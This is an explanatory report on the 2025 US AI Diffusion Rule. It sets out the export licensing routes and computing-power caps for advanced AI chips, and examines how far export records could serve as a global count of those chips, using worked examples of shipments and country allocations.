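# The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule as an attempted global accounting of AI chips

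## What was the AI Diffusion Rule, and what could US export records show before it?

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation that required government authorization to ship advanced AI chips to any country. Most authorizations came with caps and reporting duties. The rule defined these chips by a performance limit that included Nvidia's H100, and it also covered the boards and servers that contain them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on commercial goods with military uses, issued the rule in the last days of the Biden administration. The official text, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025. The rule took legal effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply, and until January 2026 for a few of the security requirements.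 On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Commerce had still not taken the formal steps to repeal it in May 2026, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. BIS removed most of the rule through a new one on 19 November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes.

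This episode is of particular interest to people who want limits on frontier AI training, because a rule that put chip shipments everywhere under one licensing office looked like a possible way to count the chips. Training the most advanced models takes large clusters of them, according to another law firm's client alert, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025). If governments agreed to cap the size of training runs, inspectors could check compliance only at data centers they knew about, and a developer that meant to break the cap would use one they didn't. Inspectors would therefore need a count of the chips, with their owners and locations, before they could check what the chips were doing. Chips are easier to track than training runs, which may leave little trace outside the building where they happen, because chips are physical goods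 that few companies can make and that someone has to ship.

### How US export law reaches a chip

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which continue to apply to controlled goods after they leave the United States. An export is a shipment out of the country. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. For example, a server might go from Texas to Singapore (an export), then to a company in Malaysia (a reexport), and then to a second company in Malaysia (an in-country transfer).

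The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can regulate these movements only if the item is "subject to the EAR". *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, covers everything physically in the United States, US-origin goods wherever they are, and foreign-made goods in which controlled US content exceeds a set share of the value (25 percent for most destinations). Under the foreign direct product rules, it also covers certain goods made abroad with US technology. These rules apply to an item if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a piece of equipment essential to making or testing it, is itself the direct product of such technology.

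These provisions matter a great deal for AI chips. Nvidia designs the H100 in California, but the contract manufacturer TSMC fabricates it in Taiwan, and a chip shipped from there to a third country may never enter the US. Gibson Dunn points out that most advanced chips made anywhere still depend on some US software or technology, or on equipment derived from it. Each foreign direct product rule also has a destination scope. Before 2025, the rule for advanced chips applied only to those bound for countries or buyers that the chip controls already covered. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it to chips "destined to any location worldwide", according to the regulation's text in the policy archive AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

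Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The Commerce Control List sorts controlled items into entries by what they are. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090.a, and computers and boards that contain them fall under 4A090.a. Some chips belong under another entry, for example because of their encryption features, and for these the list has parallel paragraphs ending in ".z".

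A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, and the seller has to apply for it. A license exception is a standing permission to ship without applying if the seller meets stated conditions. If the regulations require neither, the seller ships the goods under the label "no license required", and BIS receives no application.

### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

The control entries, and later the caps in the AI Diffusion Rule, depend on a single measure of a chip's power, total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations that the chip can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip handles:

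TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The version of the H100 for large servers performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip is roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is halved, so the TPP is nearly the same. Under the October 2023 version of entry 3A090.a, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more counts as advanced, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

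The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) provides a rough check. It cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP, a threshold in the November 2026 rule, equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s, or about 16,000 TPP per H100.

The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs, as the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A whole country's purchases can therefore be stated as one number even when the chips are of different models. That number can be compared with the TPP needed to train a large model. The AI Diffusion Rule also controlled the weights of some AI models (the numbers that training produces and that make a model work), starting at models whose training took 10^26 operations. One H100 running at full speed for 90 days performs about 7.7 ×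 10^21 operations, so reaching 10^26 in 90 days would take about 13,000 of them. At a more realistic average of 40 percent of top speed, the developer would need about 32,500, or some 514 million TPP.

But TPP is a theoretical maximum. It leaves out memory and the connections between chips, both of which affect how well a cluster can train a large model. A TPP total also doesn't show whether the owner trains models on the chips, rents them out or keeps them in storage.

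### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

BIS introduced its first broad controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), they covered the chips and the computers that contain them. They were part of a larger package against China's chip industry. Gibson Dunn describes a chokepoint strategy, in which BIS controlled parts of the supply chain where the United States and its allies had a clear lead: the chips, the machines that make them, the parts of those machines, and the software. A leading reason for the controls was China's use of AI for military modernization and surveillance.

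A year later, on 17 October 2023, BIS revised the controls. The revision kept the license requirement for all of China and extended the controls to more products and countries, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. From then on, sellers had to consider both the destination and the buyer's ownership.

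The destination test required a license for countries in three of the EAR's country groups: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (US arms embargoes). The regulations exempted a few that also belonged to groups of trusted partners. An article in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the number of countries requiring a license at approximately 40 just before the November 2026 rule, when BIS was in practice still using this older scheme. The ownership test applied everywhere. A company needed a license to receive the chips, even in London or Singapore, if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau.

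Everyone else could buy without a license. In November 2026, BIS imposed a license requirement on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw in them "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Until then, shipments to these countries had not needed a license on account of their destination. The destination test also did not cover Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and most of Europe, or sales within the United States, which are not exports.

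The ownership test also gave BIS incomplete information, because it relied on the seller to identify the buyer's parent company. If the seller concluded that the parent was harmless, it filed no application, and BIS saw neither the sale nor the reasoning. BIS believed that Chinese companies were getting around its controls and, according to Gibson Dunn, wrote that they had used "foreign subsidiaries in a range of uncontrolled destinations" to buy chips.

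License records did not cover rented computing capacity. According to WilmerHale, BIS had advised that a company providing such capacity ships nothing to its customer, so the service was not subject to the EAR. A Chinese developer could train a model on chips in a Malaysian data center without appearing in any license file. This would have been true even if every hardware sale had required a license, because the files record who owns the chips and where they are delivered, and the people using a cluster may be somewhere else.

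### What a license application and an export declaration contain

BIS got a fairly full description of the sales that did need a license. Applicants use a standard form in BIS's online system to identify themselves, the purchaser, any intermediate consignee, the ultimate consignee, the end user and the specific end use. For each item, they enter the control entry, quantity, price, manufacturer and a technical description. An official can work out the total TPP of an order from this information, as long as the description identifies the chip.

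The form has no standard box for the size of the cluster that the chips will join. The AI Diffusion Rule's text for one existing procedure, a notice that sellers must file before sending certain less restricted chips to embargoed countries, shows what BIS would want to know about a cluster. In AGORA's copy of the rule, the seller must state whether the chips are for a computing cluster, the finished cluster's aggregate TPP, and whether outside parties will use it, for example through a cloud service.

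A license application also describes only a planned sale. The buyer may take fewer chips than the license allows, or cancel, so approved licenses alone would overstate how many chips arrived.

The Automated Export System (AES) comes closer to recording what moved. Exporters or their agents use it to declare shipments, whether or not they need a license. A declaration names the exporter, the ultimate consignee and the country of destination. It also gives a customs code for the goods, their quantity and value, the control entry where one applies, and the license number or the reason none is needed. It has no field for TPP. The consignee may be a distributor or a server assembler, and the declaration does not record where the goods go next. Most shipments to Canada are exempt from declaration unless they need a license. AES also covers only goods that leave the United States, which is a serious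 limitation for chips made in Taiwan.

A hypothetical 2024 sale shows how these gaps combined. A supplier in Taiwan installs 1,000 H100s (about 15.8 million TPP) in servers and ships them directly to a Malaysian-owned data center company in Malaysia. Malaysia is outside the three country groups and the buyer has no parent in an embargoed country, so no one applies for a license. The servers never leave a US port, so no one files an AES declaration either. If the supplier had shipped them through a warehouse in California, AES would have one line naming the Malaysian consignee. If the buyer had instead been in Saudi Arabia, a D:4 country, BIS would have had an application naming the end user and stating the purpose.

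The supplier and Nvidia would presumably have invoices for all of these sales. Companies must keep records of transactions subject to the EAR for five years, and BIS can ask to see them. But companies had no general duty to submit these records, so an official trying to trace the chips would have had to know which companies to ask.

### What BIS said the rule was for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the AI Diffusion Rule's wider controls as a way to protect US national security and foreign policy interests, not as a remedy for these gaps in the records. The rule's summary gives this reason and adds that the changes together "will cultivate secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI". The preamble, which explains the rule before the legal text, opens with the aim of regulating the global spread of the most advanced AI models and of large clusters of chips.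 It lists the dangers: military and intelligence uses, help for non-experts in making weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyber operations, and mass surveillance. It also claims benefits for health care, education, food supply and work on climate change, if vetted organizations hold the models under secure conditions.

"Global accounting" is an interpretation of the rule's effects, and BIS did not declare it as an aim in its summary or opening statement of purpose. The interpretation has some support from the law firm Gibson Dunn, which thought the rule would push developers into an "ecosystem closely monitored by the United States" and a few partners, though that is the firm's own characterization. BIS came closest to describing a tally in a web page for companies, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). There it announced that exports and reexports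 of advanced chips would be "counted against" national allocations, and it promised a public table of the TPP licensed so far. The count was meant to show how much room remained under each country's cap, and it left out chips that went to data-center owners with advance approval.

The word "accounting" occurs in the regulation as the heading of a paragraph in a license exception for chip manufacturing and storage. According to AGORA's copy, suppliers that used the exception had to be able to account for the number of items that entered and left each facility, and had to update the records at least every six months. The paragraph does not require them to send those records to BIS.

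## Who could ship AI chips where under the rule?

The AI Diffusion Rule required a license to ship advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but it offered several ways to ship them without applying each time. Three were new license exceptions: Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), for buyers in and from allied countries; Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), for companies that make or store the chips; and Low Processing Performance (LPP), for small quantities. The owner of a data center could also get advance approval from BIS, either as a Universal Validated End User (UVEU), to receive chips in many countries, or as a National Validated End User (NVEU), to receive them in one. A seller who couldn't use any of these routes had to apply for an individual license.

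### Three groups of countries

The list of favored countries is in supplement no. 5 to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740*, the part of the EAR that contains the license exceptions. It names the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. In the rule's preamble, the bureau gave two criteria for listing a country. Its government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and local conditions had to encourage companies to use AI in ways that served the security interests of the United States and its allies. The listing of the United States mattered mainly for American companies that bought chips abroad.

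The middle tier consisted of every country that was neither a listed country nor under a US arms embargo, about 120 countries according to the entry on the rule in Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America*. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were listed countries. The middle tier included Poland, a NATO ally, and Switzerland, which is neutral, as well as India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Of these six, only the UAE had needed a license under the destination test of October 2023. For the other five, the AI Diffusion Rule replaced "no license required" with a choice between an exception, an advance approval and a license.

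Country Group D:5 follows the State Department's list of countries under US arms embargoes, and that list prevails if the two differ. The group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as poor countries such as Haiti and Somalia, where a large AI cluster is unlikely. The rule left BIS's existing policy unchanged for these countries and Macau. Sellers needed a license, and BIS would deny applications by default.

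### Location and ownership

Whether a seller could ship chips depended on both where the chips were going and where the buyer and its ultimate parent company had their headquarters. Like the ownership test of October 2023, the headquarters test was meant to keep Chinese companies from buying through foreign subsidiaries, but it now also mattered whether the parent was in a listed country. If BIS had looked only at ownership, an American company could have put any number of chips in a country where BIS feared diversion. The table shows how the two tests combined for companies that wanted to use the chips. It omits ACM, which was for manufacturers and warehouses.

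| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Chips going to a listed country | Chips going to a middle-tier country | Chips going to D:5 or Macau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed country | AIA | UVEU, NVEU, LPP or license | License, denial presumed |
| Middle-tier country | NVEU, LPP or license | NVEU, LPP or license | License, denial presumed |
| D:5 or Macau | License, denial presumed | License, denial presumed | License, denial presumed |

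As a result, the route used for a shipment gave information about the chips. A shipment under AIA meant that the chips were going to a listed country and that the owner's parent was based in one. Under the 2023 controls, a shipment to Singapore marked "no license required" had meant only that the seller knew of no parent in an embargoed country. In the preamble, BIS gave the need for such information as one reason for the worldwide requirement, which would provide "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of the chips. This reason is closer to an accounting purpose than anything in the rule's summary.

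The rule also recorded chips under their owner, which might not be the company that took delivery. For AIA, the "ultimate consignee" was the chips' owner. For LPP, it was the parent company that ultimately owned them, so purchases by several subsidiaries would count as one company's. But the headquarters test applied only to the parent company, and a minority investor from another country would not normally have changed the result.

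### The exceptions: AIA, ACM and LPP

AIA was the route for most sales to allies. The buyer had to be in a listed country, and both the buyer and its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in listed countries. AIA covered advanced AI chips, the boards and servers containing them, and related software and technology, in any quantity. The seller had to tell the buyer which control entry applied to the goods and, with each shipment, that it was using AIA. The buyer had to sign a certificate before the first shipment, and the seller had to forward it to BIS if the purchases were large.

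The certificate contained three promises, which the buyer could depart from only with BIS's authorization:

- It would not pass the chips to any user, or for any use, that part 744 of the EAR prohibits.
- It would not pass them to a company located or headquartered outside the listed countries, or with a parent headquartered outside them.
- It would not rent computing capacity to such a company for training a model above the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations.

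The promise about renting applied to rented capacity, which BIS had treated as outside the EAR. The codified text refers only to access for training models above the threshold, so a French cloud company could still rent its chips to an Indian customer to run models or to train smaller ones. The preamble describes the promise more broadly, as covering access "sufficient to train" a model above the threshold. Under that reading, the French company could not have rented the Indian customer a very large cluster even for other work.

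For bare chips, BIS also limited AIA to those from an approved or authorized designer. It added this condition in a companion rule published on 16 January 2025, one day after the AI Diffusion Rule. The approved list has 33 companies. Nvidia and AMD are on it, as are Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, which design AI chips for their own data centers.

ACM was meant to keep the supply chain moving. An advanced chip may pass through a packaging plant, a server factory and a warehouse before it reaches the company that will use it, and some of these sites are in middle-tier countries. ACM let sellers send chips to private companies for development, production or storage anywhere outside D:5 and Macau, as long as neither the company nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in D:5 or Macau. It covered more items than AIA did, including less powerful chips and the high-bandwidth memory that goes into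 AI chips, though bare advanced chips shipped under it also had to come from an approved or authorized designer. The finished goods had to be for customers outside D:5 and Macau.

A factory that received chips under ACM could not use them for anything unrelated to making or storing them, such as training a model. Companies owned outright or controlled by a government other than the US government could not use the exception. ACM shipments did not count toward any country's cap, which avoided counting a server twice, once when its chips entered a Malaysian factory and again when it reached its buyer. The exception did not cover delivery to the final user, for which the seller needed separate authorization.

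LPP was for buyers that wanted far fewer chips than it takes to train a frontier model. It allowed each buyer about 1,700 H100s' worth of computing power per calendar year across all sellers. The buyer could be anywhere except D:5 and Macau, and its parent could not be headquartered there either. If another company was going to operate the chips, an owner headquartered in a listed country could count them toward the operator's limit instead of its own.

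LPP required the seller to ship directly to the buyer. According to the preamble, this ruled out sales through distributors, though a freight forwarder could handle the goods on the way. LPP also excluded in-country transfers, which license exceptions that allow reexports normally permit. A buyer that no longer needed its chips therefore could not use LPP to pass them to another company in the same country.

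The regulations were also inconsistent about LPP. A general provision in part 740 lists the only exceptions that sellers may use to send advanced AI chips to most countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which include Saudi Arabia and the UAE. In the codified text of December 2025, that list omits LPP, although LPP's own section excludes only D:5 and Macau. The omission looks like a drafting mistake, since the preamble describes LPP as open to the whole middle tier. A cautious seller with an order from Dubai would still have wanted BIS to confirm that it could use LPP.

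An older exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, covered powerful chips that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centers. BIS extended it to every destination except D:5 countries and Macau, and again excluded companies with headquarters or parent companies there. A gaming graphics card that exceeded the performance limit could therefore still be shipped to most of the world without using any of the new routes.

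The rule controlled model weights only if they were unpublished. License Exception AIA let companies from listed countries keep these weights in secure facilities anywhere outside Country Group D:5 and Macau.

### Individual licenses

If a shipment did not fit an exception and the buyer was not a validated end user, the seller could apply for a license. The application had to include a purchase order or an equally firm contract, either of which could be conditional on BIS granting the license. A license generally lasted one year. It could cover in-country transfers, so it was available for some sales that LPP excluded.

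BIS would presume approval of license applications when the buyer was headquartered in a listed country, even if the chips were going to the middle tier. For buyers headquartered in the middle tier, it would presume approval until the destination had used up its cap, and then refuse. The preamble is ambiguous about middle-tier companies with data centers in listed countries, such as an Indian company with one in France. In one place, BIS presumed approval for buyers "headquartered or located" in a listed country, but in another it applied the caps to buyers whose parent was based outside the listed countries.

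### How a data center owner became a validated end user

In October 2024, BIS opened its existing program for pre-approved buyers to data centers. The AI Diffusion Rule split that data-center authorization into two types, universal (UVEU) and national (NVEU). Only a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country could become a UVEU. A single approval then let it build data centers anywhere except D:5 countries and Macau, subject to limits on the share of its computing power that it placed abroad. An NVEU could be from any country outside D:5 and Macau, including a listed country, but it had a separate cap for each country where it operated.

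The company that owned the chips had to apply for authorization. Often one company owns a data center's building, another owns the servers, and a third runs them. If the owner and the operator of the chips were different companies, both needed an authorization. If the owner could not vouch for everything in the application, it also had to name the other companies involved, and BIS could ask them for written assurances.

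Applicants had to describe their business activities and their corporate ties to government or military organizations in D:5 or Macau, including direct sales and contracts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748—Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* also required them to have a track record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards for large data centers, or a credible plan to meet them. Applicants had to let US officials review their sites, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. BIS and other agencies then examined the application.

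Besides the headquarters test, these companies faced restrictions on investment from D:5 countries and Macau under the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidelines. The guidelines exempted holdings below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, in a company whose shares traded mainly on an exchange in a listed country. A Chinese state fund's 5 percent stake in a Singaporean data center company would not have made the company Chinese under the headquarters test, but it would have been too large for this exemption.

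BIS would add successful applicants to a public list in the EAR so that sellers could see who qualified. They could list a corporate address instead of the data center's physical address. Export declarations could also show whether a shipment used UVEU or NVEU authorization, because *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a notice to companies that file declarations in AES, gave the two separate codes. The notice also excluded D:5 and Macau from the countries that filers could enter for a UVEU.

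Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024) reported that the October 2024 program also required the host country's government to give the US government assurances about the technology a data center received. An NVEU may have needed a similar arrangement, since BIS created the NVEU out of that program. But the preamble's description of the NVEU mentions only the company's application and the agencies' review. The preamble discusses agreements between governments in connection with individual licenses, for which a country's cap could rise by up to 100 percent if it gave suitable security assurances. BIS was to name these countries in supplement no. 5, paragraph (b), which was still empty in December 2025.

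### Four shipments

Suppose a French company orders 5,000 H100s for a data center near Paris. The company has no foreign parent, so both the destination and the headquarters are in a listed country. The seller can ship the chips under AIA without BIS approval. If the company later wants to move 1,000 of the chips to a new site in Poland, AIA does not cover the move, because Poland is in the middle tier. The company would need UVEU or NVEU status, a license, or room under LPP's annual limit.

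A US cloud company could not use AIA to ship chips to its new data center in Malaysia, because AIA requires an eligible destination as well as an eligible headquarters. The company would probably become a UVEU, since it could then use the same approval in other countries. Without that status, it could apply to be an NVEU for Malaysia, or its supplier could apply for a license with a presumption of approval. LPP would be of little use, because a large data center would need many times its annual limit.

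An Indian university could buy 500 H100s under LPP if the seller ships them directly to the university. The order comes to about 7.9 million TPP, less than a third of the annual limit. If the university buys from a distributor in Mumbai that already has the chips in stock, the sale is an in-country transfer and needs another authorization, most likely a license that counts toward India's cap. LPP's annual limit applies to the buyer's ultimate parent, so if a public university's ultimate parent is the government, the university might have to share one limit with every other public body that buys chips under LPP.

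The last buyer is a company in Germany with a Chinese parent. It is in a listed country, but its parent's headquarters rule out AIA, ACM, LPP and validated status. The supplier can only apply for a license, and BIS will presume denial, even for a single H100. Shipments to the company had needed a license since October 2023, so the AI Diffusion Rule changed little for it. Shipments to an Indian-owned company in Germany needed no license before the rule, but under it the company would have to use LPP, become an NVEU or have its supplier apply for a license.

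## How did the rule cap computing power, and who kept count?

The AI Diffusion Rule limited the computing power that could go to a country, a data-center company or a small buyer, depending on which route the seller used. The AIA and ACM routes had no cap. BIS set the limits on the other routes in TPP or, for UVEUs, as shares of a company's total TPP. The table converts the fixed limits to H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each.

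| Cap | Limit | Period | Whom it bound | Who held the running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National allocation | 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) | 2025 to 2027 together | Buyers under license in each middle-tier country | BIS |
| National allocation after government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP (about 100,000 H100s) | 2025 to 2027 together | The same buyers, in countries that BIS had listed | BIS |
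| NVEU limit | 633 million TPP, rising to 5.064 billion (about 40,000 to 320,000 H100s) | Chips installed in each quarter | Each NVEU, separately in each country | The NVEU |
| LPP limit | 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) | Each calendar year | Each buyer's ultimate parent | The buyer |
| UVEU shares | At most 25% of total computing power outside the listed countries, 7% in any one country outside them and, for US companies, 50% outside the United States | No end date | Each UVEU, with its parents and subsidiaries | The UVEU |

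BIS seems to have based the NVEU limits on round numbers of chips. At 15,825 TPP per chip, almost exactly the H100's figure, the limits come to 40,000 chips, 60,000, 80,000 and so on.

### The national allocation

Every middle-tier country, from India to Malta, had the same allocation. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described it as the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs, the type of processor that most AI systems run on. The allocation capped the total chips installed from 2025 to 2027, and earlier shipments did not count. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the rule's preamble that companies in these countries would still be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier". A single cluster containing the entire allocation and running at 40 percent of top speed would perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations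 in 90 days, slightly more than the rule's threshold for controlled models.

Only licensed chips counted against a country's allocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained on its web page that a company's purchases would therefore stop counting once it gained advance approval. Shipments under the LPP exception apparently didn't count either. The section on LPP doesn't mention the allocation, but BIS totaled only licensed items, and a shipment under an exception has no license. If ten buyers in one country each used their full LPP limit for three years, they could bring in 807 million TPP, more than the country's whole allocation.

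Licenses for American companies without UVEU status also counted toward a country's allocation. Under the preamble, the presumption of approval for these companies did not depend on the allocation, so they could use up computing power that local buyers needed without facing the same limit. The codified text is less clear, because its paragraph on capped countries covers any application to ship to one of them.

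The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the running total for each capped country, which it planned to track from applicants' purchase orders. Applicants had to file a separate application for each of these countries and state the total TPP of each item. BIS's public "Country Allocation Dashboard" showed the TPP already used, which exporters could subtract from 790 million to see how much remained. The dashboard was dated 15 January 2025, four months before companies had to comply. Even an up-to-date dashboard would have left out applications that BIS was still reviewing, so two exporters could have been counting on the same remaining TPP.

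The licensed total would also have been a poor measure of the chips installed. BIS would count a purchase when it granted the license, although the buyer might later cancel the order. According to the preamble, chips would stop counting if their owners lost, moved or resold them, or if they broke. But section 742.6 of the EAR, which sets out the calculation, has no such deduction for countries. For example, someone reselling chips within a country would generally need a license, which would add the same chips to the national total a second time unless BIS subtracted the first one.

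The preamble and the codified text also give different counting periods. In the preamble, BIS planned to total the items licensed "in a given calendar year", but under section 742.6 it would count them "cumulatively beginning in 2025". If the count had reset each January, a country could have received 2.37 billion TPP over the three years. The yearly wording is probably a mistake, since the preamble says elsewhere that 790 million TPP covers the entire period.

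Once BIS had licensed the full allocation, it would review further applications under a "policy of denial". On paper this was stricter than the "presumption of denial" for China. A local company that still wanted chips could use LPP or apply to become an NVEU. It could also rent capacity in a UVEU's data center, though not to train a model above the threshold. BIS wrote that it intended the allocations to encourage companies to qualify for advance approval. It set no allocations for the years after 2027 and planned to decide them through annual reviews with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

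The White House said that governments giving assurances could double their allocation to 100,000 of "today's advanced GPUs" if they aligned their export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States, but the regulation allowed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to grant less. An exporter could start the process by requesting a higher allocation in its license application and naming the foreign officials whom BIS should contact. The same diplomacy could help local data-center companies, because BIS's guidelines list an arrangement between governments as a condition for national validated end users (NVEUs) from the middle tier. Under Section 748.15, the main provision on validated end users, the United States only "may" seek assurances before approving one.

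### Quarterly limits for NVEUs

The limit for an NVEU started at 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025. It rose by 316.5 million each quarter to 1.899 billion in the first quarter of 2026, then by 791.25 million each quarter to 5.064 billion in early 2027, where it stayed for the rest of that year. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) gives this final limit as 320,000 advanced GPUs.

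These figures were ceilings on the company's total installed computing power in the country, so it could not add the quarterly figures together. For example, an NVEU with 1.5 billion TPP in Malaysia in March 2026 could install another 399 million that month. On 1 April the ceiling would rise, and the company could install 791 million more. Chips that it lost, moved or sold would no longer count, and here the codified text does include the deduction. But the text has no exemption for chips that arrived before 2025, so a company's older stock would apparently have used up some of its limit.

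BIS estimated the size of the clusters needed to train the largest models and how fast those clusters would grow, then set the schedule's limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind that estimate. This kept each NVEU behind the frontier but did not cap a country's total, because several NVEUs could operate in one country, each with its own ceiling. In 2027, two NVEUs in Malaysia could have had 10.1 billion TPP between them, nearly 13 times the national allocation.

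The NVEU kept its own running total. A seller could find the quarter's limit in the regulations and check that the buyer was on the public list, but would have to ask the buyer how much it had already installed. BIS would learn of the company's inventory from reports twice a year, while the limit changed every quarter through 2026. Export declarations offered only a partial check. An official could select one country's declarations that carried the NVEU code, listed as C77 in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, but these would not include the TPP or cover servers shipped directly from Taiwan.

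### The yearly limit for small buyers

The LPP limit applied to new shipments in a calendar year, unlike the NVEU limit, which applied to the whole installed stock. An LPP buyer could therefore receive 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 in January. At 40 percent of top speed, a cluster of 26.9 million TPP would take almost five years to perform 10^26 operations.

No single seller could track a buyer's total purchases, so the buyer had to track them and sign a certificate for each seller. Subsidiaries shared one limit, so before signing, each would have to find out what every other company in its group had bought that year. There was no public table of LPP purchases to consult.

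The certificate also left out part of what BIS had described in the preamble. The buyer was to certify both that it had not yet reached 26.9 million TPP and that the new order would not take it over that limit, but the model certificate in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) has only the first statement. A buyer that had already received 25 million TPP could truthfully sign it for an order of 5 million more. The shipment would break the limit, but the seller would not know unless it asked for the buyer's actual total. BIS would receive copies of the certificates, and the buyer had to notify BIS on reaching the limit.

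### One country's balance over a year

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule and Portugal, a middle-tier country, began 2026 with none of its allocation used. All the chips in this example are H100s. The example leaves out AIA because sellers could not use it to ship chips to the middle tier.

| Month | Transaction | Million TPP | Portugal's remaining allocation, million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | A US cloud company receives 20,000 chips as a UVEU | 316.5 | 790.0 |
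| March | A Japanese company installs 60,000 chips as an NVEU | 949.4 | 790.0 |
| April | A university buys 1,000 chips under LPP | 15.8 | 790.0 |
| May | A Portuguese telecom company gets a license for 25,000 chips | 395.6 | 394.4 |
| June | A server factory receives 5,000 chips under ACM | 79.1 | 394.4 |
| August | A Portuguese data-center company gets a license for 15,000 chips | 237.4 | 157.0 |
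| September | The university gets a license to sell 500 of its chips to a local start-up | 7.9 | 149.1 |
| October | A US company without UVEU status gets a license for 5,000 chips | 79.1 | 70.0 |

The Japanese company's chips are well within its own limit of 1.899 billion TPP for the quarter. The university's sale counts against the allocation even though no new chips enter Portugal, because the chips first arrived without a license. The factory's chips do not count, because they were exported under License Exception ACM.

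In November another Portuguese company applies for 10,000 chips, or 158.2 million TPP, but only 70 million remains. The company could reduce its order to about 4,400 chips. To get all 10,000, it would have to become an NVEU or wait for its government to win a higher allocation.

If all the licensed chips have arrived by then, users in Portugal have received 126,000 H100s during the year, or about 2 billion TPP. An up-to-date dashboard would show 720 million TPP licensed, about 36 percent of that total. Readers could use it to judge whether another license was likely, but it would greatly understate the country's computing power.

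### Shares of a UVEU's worldwide total

A UVEU had no fixed ceiling. It could install more chips abroad if it also installed enough of them in the right places elsewhere. For a US company, the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidelines come to three conditions:

TPP outside the listed countries ÷ worldwide TPP ≤ 25%

TPP in any one country outside them ÷ worldwide TPP ≤ 7%

TPP outside the United States ÷ worldwide TPP ≤ 50%

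A UVEU from another listed country, such as Japan, faced only the first two limits. The worldwide figure covered all advanced AI chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, including those in its home country. It included chips the company had designed itself, if they were powerful enough, but not chips it rented from another owner.

In its client alert *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), the law firm Wiley expected the largest US cloud companies to be the main early recipients of UVEU status. A US company with 10 billion TPP, or about 632,000 H100s, could place up to 2.5 billion TPP (25 percent) across the middle tier, 700 million (7 percent) in any one middle-tier country, and 5 billion (50 percent) outside the United States. It would need data centers in at least four middle-tier countries to use the full 25 percent. Morrison Foerster thought the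 7 percent limit would probably amount to hundreds of thousands of chips, but a company would have to own almost 2.9 million H100s worldwide to place even 200,000 in one middle-tier country.

Now suppose BIS knows exactly what this company has abroad but has only the company's word that it has 6 billion TPP in the United States. The last column of the table shows its shares if the true US figure is 3.5 billion.

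| Where the chips are | Million TPP | Share if US stock is 6 billion | Share if US stock is 3.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland and Japan | 1,800 | 18% | 24% |
| Malaysia | 700 | 7% | 9.3% |
| Brazil | 650 | 6.5% | 8.7% |
| India | 500 | 5% | 6.7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 350 | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| All middle-tier countries | 2,200 | 22% | 29.3% |
| All countries outside the United States | 4,000 | 40% | 53.3% |

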